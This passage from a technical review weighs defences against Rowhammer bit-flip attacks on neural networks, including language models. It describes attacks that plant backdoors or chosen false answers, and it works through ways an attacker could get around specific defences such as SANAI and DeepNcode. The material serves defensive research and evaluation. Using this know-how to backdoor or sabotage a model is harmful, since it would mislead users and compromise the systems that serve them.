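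The attack also worked on a real server, where the median accuracy of all ten models fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet-18 fell from 95.9 to 10.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, and Llama-3.2-3B from 62.2 to 25 per cent on a multiple-choice exam with four options. Further training doesn't make the attacker's plan obsolete, because it changes the biases' values but not their locations.

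Abumandour and colleagues argue that RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots leave these numbers exposed. This follows from how the three defences work, but the researchers did not run the attack against any of them. Of the two defences they did test, clipping unusually large signals left the attack's success rate unchanged, and *Aegis* raised the median number of flips for ResNet-18 from four to six.

CoarseHammer is an untargeted attack, and its random flips could not make a shopping agent prefer Adidas. A targeted attacker would need to choose bits in the high-precision numbers more carefully. This may be possible, since Abumandour and colleagues cite an earlier attack that caused a chosen misclassification by changing a single bias. Flip-S, the targeted attack on scale factors, also works outside the integer weights. A defender who ran every known search on only the integer weights would miss both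 kinds of attack.

A defender may also have to protect more than the model's weights. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) examines bit flips in the program code that runs a network. It searches for "superbits", which are bits that are vulnerable in every program in a set where the network structure is the same but the weights differ. An attacker can find them without seeing the victim's weights. A defender can use the same method, but only after deciding to look at the code.

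### When a defence helps the wrong attacker

A defender who guesses the attacker's goal wrong may do harm as well as waste effort. Binarisation, one defence against bit flips, retrains a network so that many of its weights can only be −1 or +1, and a flip can then only switch such a weight between those two values. This works well against untargeted attacks. According to figures that Abumandour and colleagues cite, it raised the average number of flips that the progressive bit search needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541.

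Wang and colleagues compared binarisation with *Aegis* and found that binarisation made one targeted attack easier. The attack, TBT, flips bits in the final layer so that the network assigns inputs containing a trigger to a class the attacker has chosen. For a similar success rate, it needed 206 flips on an ordinary network and only 50 on the binarised version. This may be because TBT changes a fixed number of weights and often has to flip several bits in each. If the final layer is binarised too, one flip per weight is enough.

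The reversal did not happen in every case. Wang and colleagues tested eight combinations of network and dataset with a limit of 50 flips. Binarisation raised TBT's success rate in five and lowered it in three, while it raised ProFlip's in four and lowered it in four. The clearest harm was with the integer-optimisation attack on a single image. That attack already succeeded every time on all four ordinary ResNet-32 networks, and binarisation raised its success rate on all four VGG-16 networks from between 52 and 81 per cent to at least 98 per cent.

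Blocking a bit doesn't retrain the model, so it should not make the model more vulnerable in this way. The comparison is still a reason not to treat success against untargeted attacks as evidence about targeted ones.

### How much can a defender do without this knowledge?

A defender doesn't have to identify the exact attack in advance. They could simulate many attacks and protect every bit those attacks find. This would cover more possibilities than the 100-bit test did, and the attacker would have to find a set of flips that all the simulations missed. Against untargeted attacks, Zhou and colleagues' repeated simulations worked well even when the attacker searched again, and Galil and colleagues' size ranking had some success without simulating an attack.

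Some evidence suggests that a rough simulation can also help against a targeted attack it does not imitate. *Aegis* damaged a copy of a network by flipping the bits with the largest gradients for its ordinary error, then used the copy to train extra classifiers added to the original. Against a version of ProFlip designed to defeat *Aegis*, this training lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 18 percentage points, and by 9 on average. *Aegis* trains classifiers instead of blocking bits, so this doesn't show that a blocked list would transfer equally well to other attacks.

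The more of the model a defence covers, the less the defender has to know about the attacker. To pick 100 bits out of billions, the defender has to match the attacker closely on almost every line of the first table, but to protect an entire final layer, they only have to know that the attacker will stay within it. Broader protection sometimes has to cover only a small amount of memory. For example, the high-precision numbers that CoarseHammer attacks in Llama-3.2-3B occupy 227 memory pages, which is less than a megabyte.

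Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, had already proposed such a defence along with an earlier form of the attack. The defence keeps three copies of the high-precision numbers and takes a majority vote. On the small networks tested, it added an average of 0.3 per cent to the running time and at most 8.2 per cent to storage. A defender who knows about the weakness can therefore protect against it easily, but several earlier defences did not.

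Testing against several known attacks is a sensible precaution. *DeepNcode* (2024) does this for a different kind of protection, using three attacks with different goals and search methods. In a more demanding test of blocking, the defender would choose the protected bits using all but one of the attacks, and the experimenters would then run the remaining attack with a new search. This would be closer to the situation of a real defender, who has to choose what to protect before seeing the attack.

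## Do these tests assume a stronger attacker than a real one?

Most of these tests do assume a stronger attacker than a real one. In the shopping-agent test and most other simulations, the attacker could read every weight and flip any bit that the defender had not blocked. On a real computer, an attacker can flip only the bits in faulty memory cells, and may not know the weights. If these limits already rule out most of the attacker's options, blocking a few more bits might achieve more in practice than it did in the tests.

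This objection is partly valid for small models and for memory that is hard to disturb. It is weaker for large models, which contain so many useful bits that attackers have succeeded with access to only a small fraction of them.

### Which bits can a real attacker flip?

Rowhammer works only on memory cells that lose their charge unusually easily, and the positions of these cells differ from chip to chip. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues tested 128 megabytes of DDR3, an older generation of computer memory, and found that 381,962 cells, or 0.036 per cent, would flip. Across 20 DDR3 and DDR4 chips, the average number of flips per 4,096-byte page ranged from about 1 to 109.

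A faulty cell normally flips in only one direction, so an attacker who needs to change a 0 to a 1 can't use a cell that only flips from 1 to 0.

Attackers have some influence over which part of memory holds each page of the model, so they can try to match a chosen bit to a suitable cell. This usually works for one bit per page. For several bits, a single page of memory would need faulty cells in all the right places. Tol and colleagues estimate the chance of finding such a page as

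P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/S × (n−1)/(S−1) × …)ᴺ

with one fraction for each chosen flip. Here n is the number of faulty cells in a page, S is the 32,768 bits a page holds, and N is the number of pages tested. With 34 faulty cells per page and 32,768 pages, the chance is close to 100 per cent for one chosen flip, 3 per cent for two and 0.003 per cent for three.

The last two figures are probably too high, because 381,962 flips spread over all the pages come to about 12 per page, not 34, and the formula also counts cells that flip in the wrong direction. One chosen flip is still almost certain after both corrections.

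A limit of one flip per page matters most for small models and for attacks that concentrate on one layer. A language model with 8 billion 8-bit weights fills nearly two million pages, so an attacker could easily place 50 flips on 50 different pages unless the search mostly selects bits from a few pages.

### An attack with few usable cells

In 2020, Yao and colleagues measured how much a shortage of faulty cells hampers an untargeted attack. Their memory had about 600,000 cells that would flip, and they let the search use a random 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of them. The goal was to reduce the accuracy of four 8-bit classifiers on CIFAR-10 to about 10 per cent, the level of guessing.

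The second column of the table estimates how many of a model's bits the attacker could still reach. A page has 32,768 bit positions, and each can flip in two directions, which makes 65,536 combinations. If c usable cells are scattered at random, they cover a share of 1 − e^(−c/65,536) of these combinations.

| Usable cells | Model bits within reach | AlexNet and VGG-11 | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
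| 600,000 | Nearly all | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| 60,000 | About 60% | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| 6,000 | About 9% | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Accuracy fell to 15.75%, short of the goal |
| 600 | About 0.9% | Attack succeeded | Attack missed the goal | Attack failed |

The experiment is therefore equivalent to blocking bits at random. In the harshest condition, about 99 per cent of bits were blocked, and the accuracy of two of the four networks still fell to the level of guessing.

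The attack on VGG-11 needed three flips when all the cells were available. When only 0.9 per cent of bits are within reach, the chance that all three bits in any particular set are among them is less than one in a million. The attacker still found a set that worked, so VGG-11 probably has millions of such sets.

Size doesn't fully explain which networks resisted the attack, because VGG-11 and VGG-16 are almost the same size. The number of flips needed also seems to matter. With all the cells available, the attack needed 3 flips on VGG-11, 5 on AlexNet, 13 on VGG-16 and 21 on ResNet-20, and more flips are harder to achieve when most bits can't be flipped. ResNet-20 was also by far the smallest network, filling fewer than 70 pages compared with more than 30,000 for VGG-11, and the search could choose only one bit from each page.

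Yao and colleagues also tried a weaker form of Rowhammer that left about 3,300 usable cells. It again reduced the accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 to the level of guessing, but it did not do so for the other two networks. With fewer usable cells, the attack on VGG-11 needed six flips instead of three.

A defender who chose the bits carefully would do better than one who blocked bits at random. But they would have to protect almost the whole model to match the amount of blocking in this experiment.

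### Backdoors under real memory limits

A shortage of usable bits might hamper backdoor attacks more than untargeted ones. Tol and colleagues found that it severely weakened most of the existing backdoor attacks they tried, so they designed a new attack.

The researchers first tested older attacks, including TBT, which changes only the final layer. In a simulated attack on ResNet-20, flipping the 44 bits TBT selected made the network classify 95 per cent of images with the trigger as the attacker's class. But that layer fits in a single memory page, so the researchers could match only one of the 44 flips to a faulty cell. With that one flip, the success rate was below 5 per cent.

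Their own attack flips at most one bit in each memory page, spreads the flips across many layers, and adjusts the trigger image while choosing which bits to flip. The table compares the two attacks on three networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, followed by two that classify ImageNet images.

| Network | TBT's success rate in simulation | TBT's success rate under real limits | Flips in the redesigned attack | Its success rate under real limits |
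|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 95.4% | 4.7% | 10 | 92.7% |
| ResNet-32 | 89.7% | 8.4% | 95 | 89.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.8% | 48.1% | 99 | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 1,463 | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 0.10% | 1,475 | 96.2% |

The redesigned attack also stayed fairly well hidden. ResNet-20's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.8 to 89.0 per cent.

TBT's results support the objection, because a simulation that allowed any flip made a nearly useless attack look excellent. The redesigned attack weakens the objection, at least for the smaller networks. On ImageNet, the attack needs more than 1,400 flips, which is a serious obstacle. Yao and colleagues took about five seconds per flip on their machine, so an attack on ResNet-50 would last about two hours.

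No one has published a test of this kind for the attack on shopping agents. For *TFL*, an attack that plants false answers in language models, Guo and colleagues set up Rowhammer on a machine with DDR3 memory and found 5.49 million usable cells, split almost evenly between the two flip directions. They don't report success rates measured on that machine.

### Attackers who know less about the model

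Many organisations deploy public models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their weights secret, and an attacker who can't read them can't run the usual gradient search. Since late 2024, researchers have published several attacks that need less information, including CoarseHammer, which needs only the network's structure.

*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has recovered 60 to 90 per cent of the weight data and has no sample images. Most weights are small, so the attacker fills each gap with the bits that bring the weight closest to zero. The attack then finds the filter with the largest weights for its size, flips the sign bit of that filter's largest weight, and repeats.

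With 80 per cent recovered, 20 flips reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on a 100-class image set from 69.8 to 8.1 per cent. With 60 per cent recovered, 20 flips left it at about 50 per cent. ResNet-50 was more resistant, and with 60 per cent recovered it still scored about 40 per cent after 100 flips.

Ghavami and colleagues also ran the ordinary gradient search on partly recovered models. On a ResNet-50 with 90 per cent recovered, the search lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points with 100 flips, while their own attack lowered it by 44 points with 20. The comparison is unfair to the gradient search because they filled in the missing bits at random, which would create many large weights that the real model does not have.

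The attacker needs the network's structure and most of its weights, and has to extract both through other attacks on the same machine.

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that needs no gradients and no access to the victim's weights or data. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture and finds the layer that most changes the spread of the model's internal signals, then ranks that layer's weights by their size multiplied by the strength of the signals they receive. At most 16 flips left 8-bit models unable to write coherent text.

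A separately trained model would have different weights and probably different critical bits, so the attack is more plausible against a fine-tuned copy of the public model. The experiments vary the task and the data, but they appear to search for critical bits in the same public models they attack. They are therefore better evidence that an attacker doesn't need the victim's data than that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights.

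Almalky and colleagues also report a targeted version, with success rates of 100 per cent on Llama-2-7B after 2 flips, and about 90 per cent on Llama-3-8B after 10 and Mistral-7B after 4. This version does need test questions from the victim's task. The success rate is a weak measure of control because it is the share of multiple-choice questions with correct answer C that the model gets wrong, so a broken model that always answered A would score 100 per cent. The results don't include accuracy on the other questions, which would show whether the attack was selective.

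An attacker with less information may be easier to block. The search in *Invisible Hands* selected largely the same weights with four different public datasets, and a defender could run the same search. When Almalky and colleagues protected the weights it found in Mistral-7B and searched again, the attack needed more flips in each of three rounds. Yao and colleagues saw no such weakening in ten rounds on VGG-16. One likely reason for the difference is that the newer search covers only one layer and soon runs short of good candidates, while an attacker who knew the weights could search other layers.

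### Can attackers reach modern memory?

Much of the early evidence comes from DDR3 memory attached to ordinary processors, but large models usually run on graphics cards with their own memory. Until 2025, nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on such a card.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips in the parts of an NVIDIA A6000's memory that they tested, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. They tried four of the flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, placing each model at up to 50 positions in memory and recording the worst damage. Two flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The other two hit the mantissa and had almost no effect.

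With so few usable cells, an attack that needed 50 chosen flips would have been hopeless on that card. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, soon produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 to 758 in earlier work. On the A6000, the rate rose from 16 to about 114,000.

The 2025 experiment assumed that the card's error correction was off. In 2026, the researchers also attacked an A6000 with error correction on. About once an hour, they caused an uncorrectable error that disabled the card until someone reset it. They also used memory errors to gain administrator privileges. An attacker with that much control could presumably rewrite the weights directly, without depending on which cells can flip.

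DDR5, the newest generation of ordinary computer memory, has followed a similar course. Guo and colleagues recount that an early attack worked on only one of ten modules. In *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues then overcame DDR5's stronger built-in protections. Their attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix and took full control of a system in less than two minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that the team also found that the error correction inside DDR5 chips does not stop Rowhammer. Chips from other manufacturers may be harder to attack.

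An attacker might also avoid the graphics card's memory. In *JITterFlip* (2026), one real Rowhammer flip in the program code on the main processor disrupted language models running on a graphics card. The flip could make the server do far more work for the same answer, so that a Qwen3 request took 106 seconds instead of the usual 0.85. Blocking bits in the weights would not have prevented this attack.

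These experiments are good evidence that bit flips also affect newer hardware. But none of them included a targeted attack that flipped dozens of chosen bits in a language model, which is what the shopping-agent test simulated.

### When could a small blocked set matter?

Physical limits don't necessarily make a short list of blocked bits more effective. Suppose an attacker can reach only 0.9 per cent of a model's bits, as in the harshest condition of the 2020 experiment. If a defender blocks the 100 most critical bits without considering which ones are within reach, the attacker could probably have flipped only about one of them.

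The defender could instead test the machine's own memory to find which bits an attacker can flip, run the search on only those bits, and block the ones it selects. Each blocked bit would then be one the attacker could otherwise have flipped. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Blocking critical bits is most promising for a small model. ResNet-20 has so few pages that a shortage of usable cells stopped the attack without any blocking. When the attacker fell just short of the goal, at 15.75 per cent accuracy, taking away a few more useful bits might have made a clear difference. Blocking could also work on memory like the A6000's as it appeared in 2025, when a defender would have had only a few cells to consider.

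A tight limit on flips also helps the defender. Guo and colleagues protected the whole output layer of Qwen3-8B, a far larger set than 100 bits, and attacked the rest. The number of flips needed to plant two false answers rose from 3 to 17 with 8-bit weights, but only from 4 to 5 with 16-bit floating-point weights. An attacker limited to ten flips would have failed against the 8-bit model but succeeded against the 16-bit one. On the DDR3 machine that Yao and colleagues used, however, 14 extra flips would take little more than a minute.

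A defender who relies on usable cells being scarce also has to keep testing, because better attacks can reveal more of them. The number of known usable cells per gigabyte on the A6000 grew about 7,000-fold between the 2025 and 2026 experiments, so a list of blocked bits based on the 2025 count would have missed almost all of the cells known in 2026.

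## Which protections do not depend on predicting the attacker's bits?

Some protections cover every weight, and others stop the attacker from knowing which flips will matter when the model runs. On image classifiers, several of these methods greatly reduced the success rate of targeted attacks, in one case from above 90 per cent to below 10. None appears to have been tested against a targeted attack on a language model. Two of the most successful still rank weights or layers by sensitivity to decide where to concentrate protection, so they depend partly on prediction.

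### Leaving the network at a random exit

Aegis, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, attaches small extra classifiers, called exits, to a network's hidden layers so that it can classify an image before the final layer. For each image, the system draws three to five exits at random and takes the answer from the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, which is between 80 and 95 per cent depending on the network. If none passes, it uses the last exit drawn. Flips in the final layer do not affect images classified at an earlier exit.

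The random draw is essential. With fixed exits, more than 75 per cent of images left one version of VGG-16 through the same three exits, and an attacker could concentrate on those. Wang and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew the whole design except the random numbers. These attackers added a term to their loss for every exit:

loss = error at the final layer + sum of the errors at all the extra exits

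where "error" measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants. With 50 flips, an attack on a single chosen image succeeded 78 to 100 per cent of the time against fixed exits and 10 to 61 per cent against random ones. Two backdoor attacks succeeded 26 to 58 per cent of the time against random exits.

A success rate of 61 per cent is still high, and an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may get a new draw each time. The exits also share the network's early layers, so a flip there can affect all of them. One backdoor attack, when restricted to the first three hidden layers, succeeded on 23 to 52 per cent of images. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 to 28 percentage points, which would make it easier to notice.

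Aegis lowers accuracy by up to two percentage points. It adds about 7 megabytes to a 58-megabyte VGG-16, but it more than triples the size of the much smaller ResNet-32. Early exits roughly halved the average running time on two small devices.

### Moving the weights to unpredictable addresses

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) randomises where the weights sit in memory by inserting dummy layers and neurons that leave the network's output unchanged. A dummy layer multiplies its input by an identity matrix, and a dummy neuron has only zero weights. Either one shifts the weights stored after it to new addresses, and the system picks a new random arrangement every time it loads the model.

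Three targeted attacks on five image classifiers succeeded 77 to 100 per cent of the time without this defence and at most 21 per cent of the time with it. Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method but not the arrangement, and flipped every bit up to 11 places either side of the expected address. This attacker succeeded at most 22.9 per cent of the time.

That attempt to get around the defence was weak because the attacker tried far too small a range of shifts. A dummy layer for 64 channels contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so it can shift the weights behind it by thousands of places.

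The more important limit is that this attacker could read the original model but not the rearranged one. The attacker in the shopping-agent test could read the running model and would search that instead. Yan and colleagues propose drawing a new arrangement about every ten minutes, because Rowhammer can take hours. But Yao and colleagues needed only five seconds per flip, which would allow about 120 flips in ten minutes. The attacker would also have to read the new arrangement and finish a search in that time, which may be harder.

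ObfusBFA still looks for critical bits. It ranks weights by gradient, always inserts dummy parts before those at the top of the list, and inserts them elsewhere with a set probability. It then repeats the search on the rearranged model and starts again if any critical weight has landed on a previously critical address. A mistake in the list matters less than it would with blocking, because each insertion also moves the unlisted weights after it.

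The defence added 6.6 per cent to ResNet-20's running time and left accuracy almost unchanged, but it adds new targets. In an identity matrix stored at 8 bits, flipping the top bit of a zero turns it into roughly −1, which mixes one channel into another at full strength. Yan and colleagues consider this flip very unlikely and saw none in their tests.

### Storing every weight in a code

*DeepNcode* makes every weight harder to change, so the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker will target. It stores each weight as a longer bit pattern, or codeword, chosen so that any two valid codewords differ in at least three bits. Changing 5 to −3 takes one flip in ordinary 4-bit storage (0101 to 1101) but seven in the 7-bit version of the code.

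The designers separated values that differ only in their top bit most widely, because most flips in the attacks they studied changed that bit. They then ran those attacks on unprotected networks, recorded every weight change, and calculated how many flips the same changes would take in the code. For a single-image attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20, the average number of flips rose from 6.2 to 74.

An attacker who knew about the code would choose different changes. Galil and colleagues list redundancy coding among the defences that their sign-flip attack can get past, and DeepNcode's table of distances shows how an attacker could move a weight from one valid codeword to another. Changing 5 to −3 takes seven flips, but changing 5 to −4 takes only three. The second change is larger, and the decoder accepts the result as a normal weight. For the 7-bit code, the reported increase of nearly seven times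 could therefore shrink to about three times, though nobody tested this by running a new search against the encoded weights.

Steering is harder in real memory than this count suggests. All three flips have to land in the same weight, and therefore in the same memory page, and very few pages have faulty cells in all the right places. Wang and colleagues did make several flips in one page by getting the page moved between flips, but each flip took them tens or even hundreds of seconds. Until the last flip landed, an encoded weight would usually hold an invalid codeword, which a decoder would detect if it ran during that time.

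The code adds 50 to 75 per cent to the size of an 8-bit network, and 75 to 125 per cent to a 4-bit one. An 8-gigabyte language model would need at least 12 gigabytes. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't alter the decoding program. This is reasonable for a small device that keeps its programs in flash memory, but less so for a server that runs them from ordinary memory. The tests covered only small image classifiers.

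### Scattering the weights with a secret key

*SANAI* uses codes that detect and repair errors. Each codeword covers the high-order bits of a group of weights, and its check bits can repair a fixed number of flips. The system hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra memory. A secret key determines which weights share a codeword.

The paper illustrates the key's value with 1,000 codewords that each cover 24 weights and can correct four errors. If neighbouring weights share a codeword, an attacker can overload it with five flips in one place. If the key has scattered the weights, the attacker can't tell which ones share a codeword, and ten flips average only 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 per codeword.

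They estimate the number of errors in the worst-hit codeword, for F flips and M codewords, as

F/M + ln M / ln ln M

For ten flips, this gives 0.01 + 3.57, or about 3.6, below the limit of four. The estimate passes four when F/M reaches about 0.4, so they conclude that an attacker without the key needs around 400 flips before any codeword fails.

That figure is only a rough guide, because the formula describes how the worst case grows when the numbers are very large. Calculated directly, 400 flips across 1,000 codewords give each codeword 0.4 flips on average, and the chance that a given codeword receives five or more and fails is about 0.00006. The chance of at least one failure among the 1,000 is about 6 per cent. That chance reaches 50 per cent at about 680 flips, so on the researchers' assumptions the defence is stronger than they estimate.

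However, the calculation's assumption that every flip lands in a random codeword favours the defender. The key scatters whole weights, so the four protected bits of a weight stay in the same codeword. An attacker without the key can flip all four bits of one weight and know that its codeword has reached its limit. One more flip in any of the other 23 weights in that codeword then overloads it.

Suppose the attacker does this to 14 weights and flips a single bit in each of 42 others, making 98 flips in total. There are 14 × 42 = 588 pairs of one full weight and one single flip, and 91 pairs of two full weights. Each of these 679 pairs has about a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a codeword. The attacker therefore has nearly an even chance of overloading at least one codeword with about 100 flips, instead of 400 or 680.

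Overloading a codeword doesn't necessarily make an attack succeed, because the attacker can't choose which codeword fails, and each covers only 24 weights. Real networks also have many more codewords. The version for language models is much harder to overload in this way, since it corrects 12 errors in each group of 12 weights. An attacker would need flips in at least four weights that happened to share a codeword.

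### How SANAI performed, and what it left open

In tests, a ResNet-18 with neighbouring weights grouped together had 22 overloaded codewords after 500 flips chosen by the progressive bit search, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 10.1 per cent, the level of guessing. When the weights were scattered, the same flips overloaded no codewords and accuracy was 94.9 per cent. *SANAI* also reduced the success rate of T-BFA, an attack that makes a network misclassify images of one class as another, from 93–98 per cent to 0–8 per cent.

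But the system protects only some layers. Without extra memory, there is room for the check bits of only about 48 per cent of a model, and most of the tests protected between 10 and 40 per cent. The defender therefore has to predict which layers an attacker will target. T-BFA made 97 per cent of its flips in the final layer, which SANAI had protected.

Protecting selected weights can fail when the defender mispredicts which ones will be attacked. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten bit flips reduced the model's exam score from 71 to 27 per cent. Protecting 10 or 20 per cent of the weights did not recover any of the loss, because the attacked matrix was just outside the protected set. Protecting 30 per cent included the matrix and restored the full score. The result also depends on how the defender chooses layers. In the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, ranking layers by the size of their weights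 missed the attacked layer, while a ranking that used gradients, as the attack did, found it.

The researchers also tested the repairs against an attacker who took them into account and flipped up to 1.17 million bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model recovered completely. All those flips were in protected layers, though, so the test shows that the repairs work but not whether an attacker could succeed elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues still found critical bits after excluding a vulnerable matrix.

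For targeted attacks, the biggest gap may be the output layer, which was neither attacked nor protected in the language-model tests. Protecting that layer made it much harder to plant false answers in the 8-bit Qwen3-8B that Guo and colleagues attacked.

The key also has to stay secret on a machine the attacker shares. In Qwen2-0.5B, perplexity stayed at 17.65 when an attacker without the key made 650 errors designed to overload the code. An attacker with the key raised perplexity to 1,170 with the same number of errors.

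### Rotating a language model's weights

Liu and Chen's method, Rotated Robustness, makes individual flips less harmful instead of repairing them. It targets unusually strong internal signals, like the one behind the failures in OPT-125M, and spreads each of them over many channels by rotating the signals and the weights together. If W is a matrix of weights, x is its input and R is a rotation, then

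W x = (W Rᵀ)(R x)

because Rᵀ undoes R. The output stays the same, but the computer now stores W Rᵀ and multiplies it by the rotated signals.

A 45-degree rotation turns signals of 6 and 0 in two channels into 4.24 in each. OPT-125M has 768 channels at this point, and spreading a signal of 6 evenly over all of them would leave 6/√768, or about 0.22, in each. An error in a weight that used to multiply the strong signal would then do about 1/28 of the damage.

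Rotating the weights requires the defender to locate the unusually strong signals, but not to list the critical bits. It makes the bits more similar in importance. This should help against attacks that need only one or two flips, but it also gives an attacker many substitutes for each bit. An attacker who reads the rotated weights can run the usual search on them. The rotation also takes extra computation unless the defender can merge it into neighbouring layers.

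Liu and Chen measured damage to the model's general performance. A targeted attacker tries to avoid that damage, so the attack may depend less on the strong signals. Liu and Chen's results don't show how much rotation would hinder a targeted attack.

### Fine-tuning the model

Further training seems unlikely to change the weights enough to make an attacker's list of bits out of date. In *BitHydra*, whose attack makes a language model write far too much, the average output after fine-tuning was still above 1,775 tokens out of a maximum of 2,048.

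One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes most weights very little. *SANAI* trained two protected image classifiers for another ten passes through the data. At ordinary learning rates, every check bit hidden in the lowest bits of the weights was still readable afterward. If training barely disturbs the lowest bits, it is unlikely to change which weights matter most. Even a larger change would protect only against an attacker with an old copy of the model, because an attacker who can read the new weights can search again.

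### Checking the whole model

Integrity checks depend least on predicting which bits an attacker will flip. The defender computes a hash of all the weights before deployment, and the system recomputes it while the model is in use to detect changes. Nobody knows a practical way to change the weights without changing their hash if the hash function is a modern cryptographic one. To run faster, RADAR and HASHTAG use weaker checks or cover only some layers, so they don't provide the same assurance.

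Wang and colleagues object that these checks need a secure monitor running all the time, add overhead, and only report that something has changed. The defender has to trust the stored hash and the program that compares it, and needs a clean copy of the model to reload. The check must also read the copy of the weights that the model uses. If the model runs on a graphics card, checking a copy in the computer's main memory would miss flips on the card.

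The protection from hashing also depends on how often the check runs. A processor that could hash 10 gigabytes a second would take 0.8 seconds to check an 8-gigabyte model. If it did so once a minute, an attacker who needed five seconds per flip could make about 12 flips between checks, too few to complete an attack that needs 50. But a single flip can be enough to plant a false answer, which could reach users for up to a minute before the next check.

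A check built into the hardware can remove this delay. *SANAI* includes a design that examines each block of 16 weights on its way to the processor. In tests on a small image classifier, it detected every flip of a single bit, caused no delays, and added 0.41 per cent to the chip's logic area. It only raises an alarm, so separate software has to make the repairs.

This checker is weaker than a cryptographic hash against deliberate changes. Its code always detects up to four flips in a block, but some patterns of five or more turn one valid block into another. The designers mask the check bits with a secret sequence to prevent forgery, but because the code is linear, these patterns work whatever the mask is. An attacker would still need to make at least five exact flips within 16 neighbouring weights, which would be very hard with Rowhammer.

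### Protecting the program as well as the weights

A perfect check of the weights would still miss an attack on the program that uses them. Yan and colleagues describe FrameFlip, an attack that flips one bit in a shared mathematical library and can disrupt every neural network that relies on it. To measure how common such weak points are, they reversed each of one library's 154,554 conditional jumps, the points where a program takes one of two paths. Only 85 of the reversals lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, but an attacker needs just one. Another 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

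BitShield (2025), by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, extends protection to the compiled program that runs a network. According to Yan and colleagues, it monitors gradients while the program runs and stops the program if the gradients leave their normal range. Checksums protect the monitor. In Yan and colleagues' comparison on a compiled ResNet-50, BitShield stopped 97.9 per cent of attacks and added 8.2 per cent to the running time.

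Yan and colleagues compared BitShield with their own system, which stopped all the attacks by inserting do-nothing instructions to move the vulnerable jumps. They also point out that BitShield can't protect integer networks for which it can't compute gradients, and doesn't cover shared libraries. Both tests used untargeted attacks.

### What the tests say about targeted attacks on language models

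The next table shows how far the tests of each protection are from an attack like the one on shopping agents.

| Protection | Targeted attacks on image classifiers | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Random exits | Three, including versions adapted to the defence | None |
| Random dummy parts | Three, with a limited adaptation | None |
| A code for every weight | Two, with flip counts converted from unprotected networks | None |
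| Codewords scattered by a key | One | Attacks that ruin the model or make its answers wrong but fluent |
| Rotation | None | Attacks on general performance |
| Fine-tuning | None | An attack that lengthens the output |
| Monitoring of compiled code | None | None |

The closest test to a targeted attack on a language model used SilentStriker, which makes answers wrong but keeps them fluent. SilentStriker doesn't choose the wrong answers or limit the damage to requests with a trigger. With 160 flips, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's exam score from 70 to 37 per cent, and *SANAI* restored it to 70 per cent by protecting 60 per cent of the weights. Protecting that many weights requires hiding some check bits in the protected layers themselves.

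The missing tests matter more for rotation and partial coverage than for a cryptographic hash of the whole model. Rotation and partial coverage could work well against general damage and still leave a targeted attacker enough useful bits. A hash of the whole model changes whenever any weight changes, whatever the attacker's goal, so the main things to test for that kind of check are how quickly it runs and whether an attacker can tamper with it.
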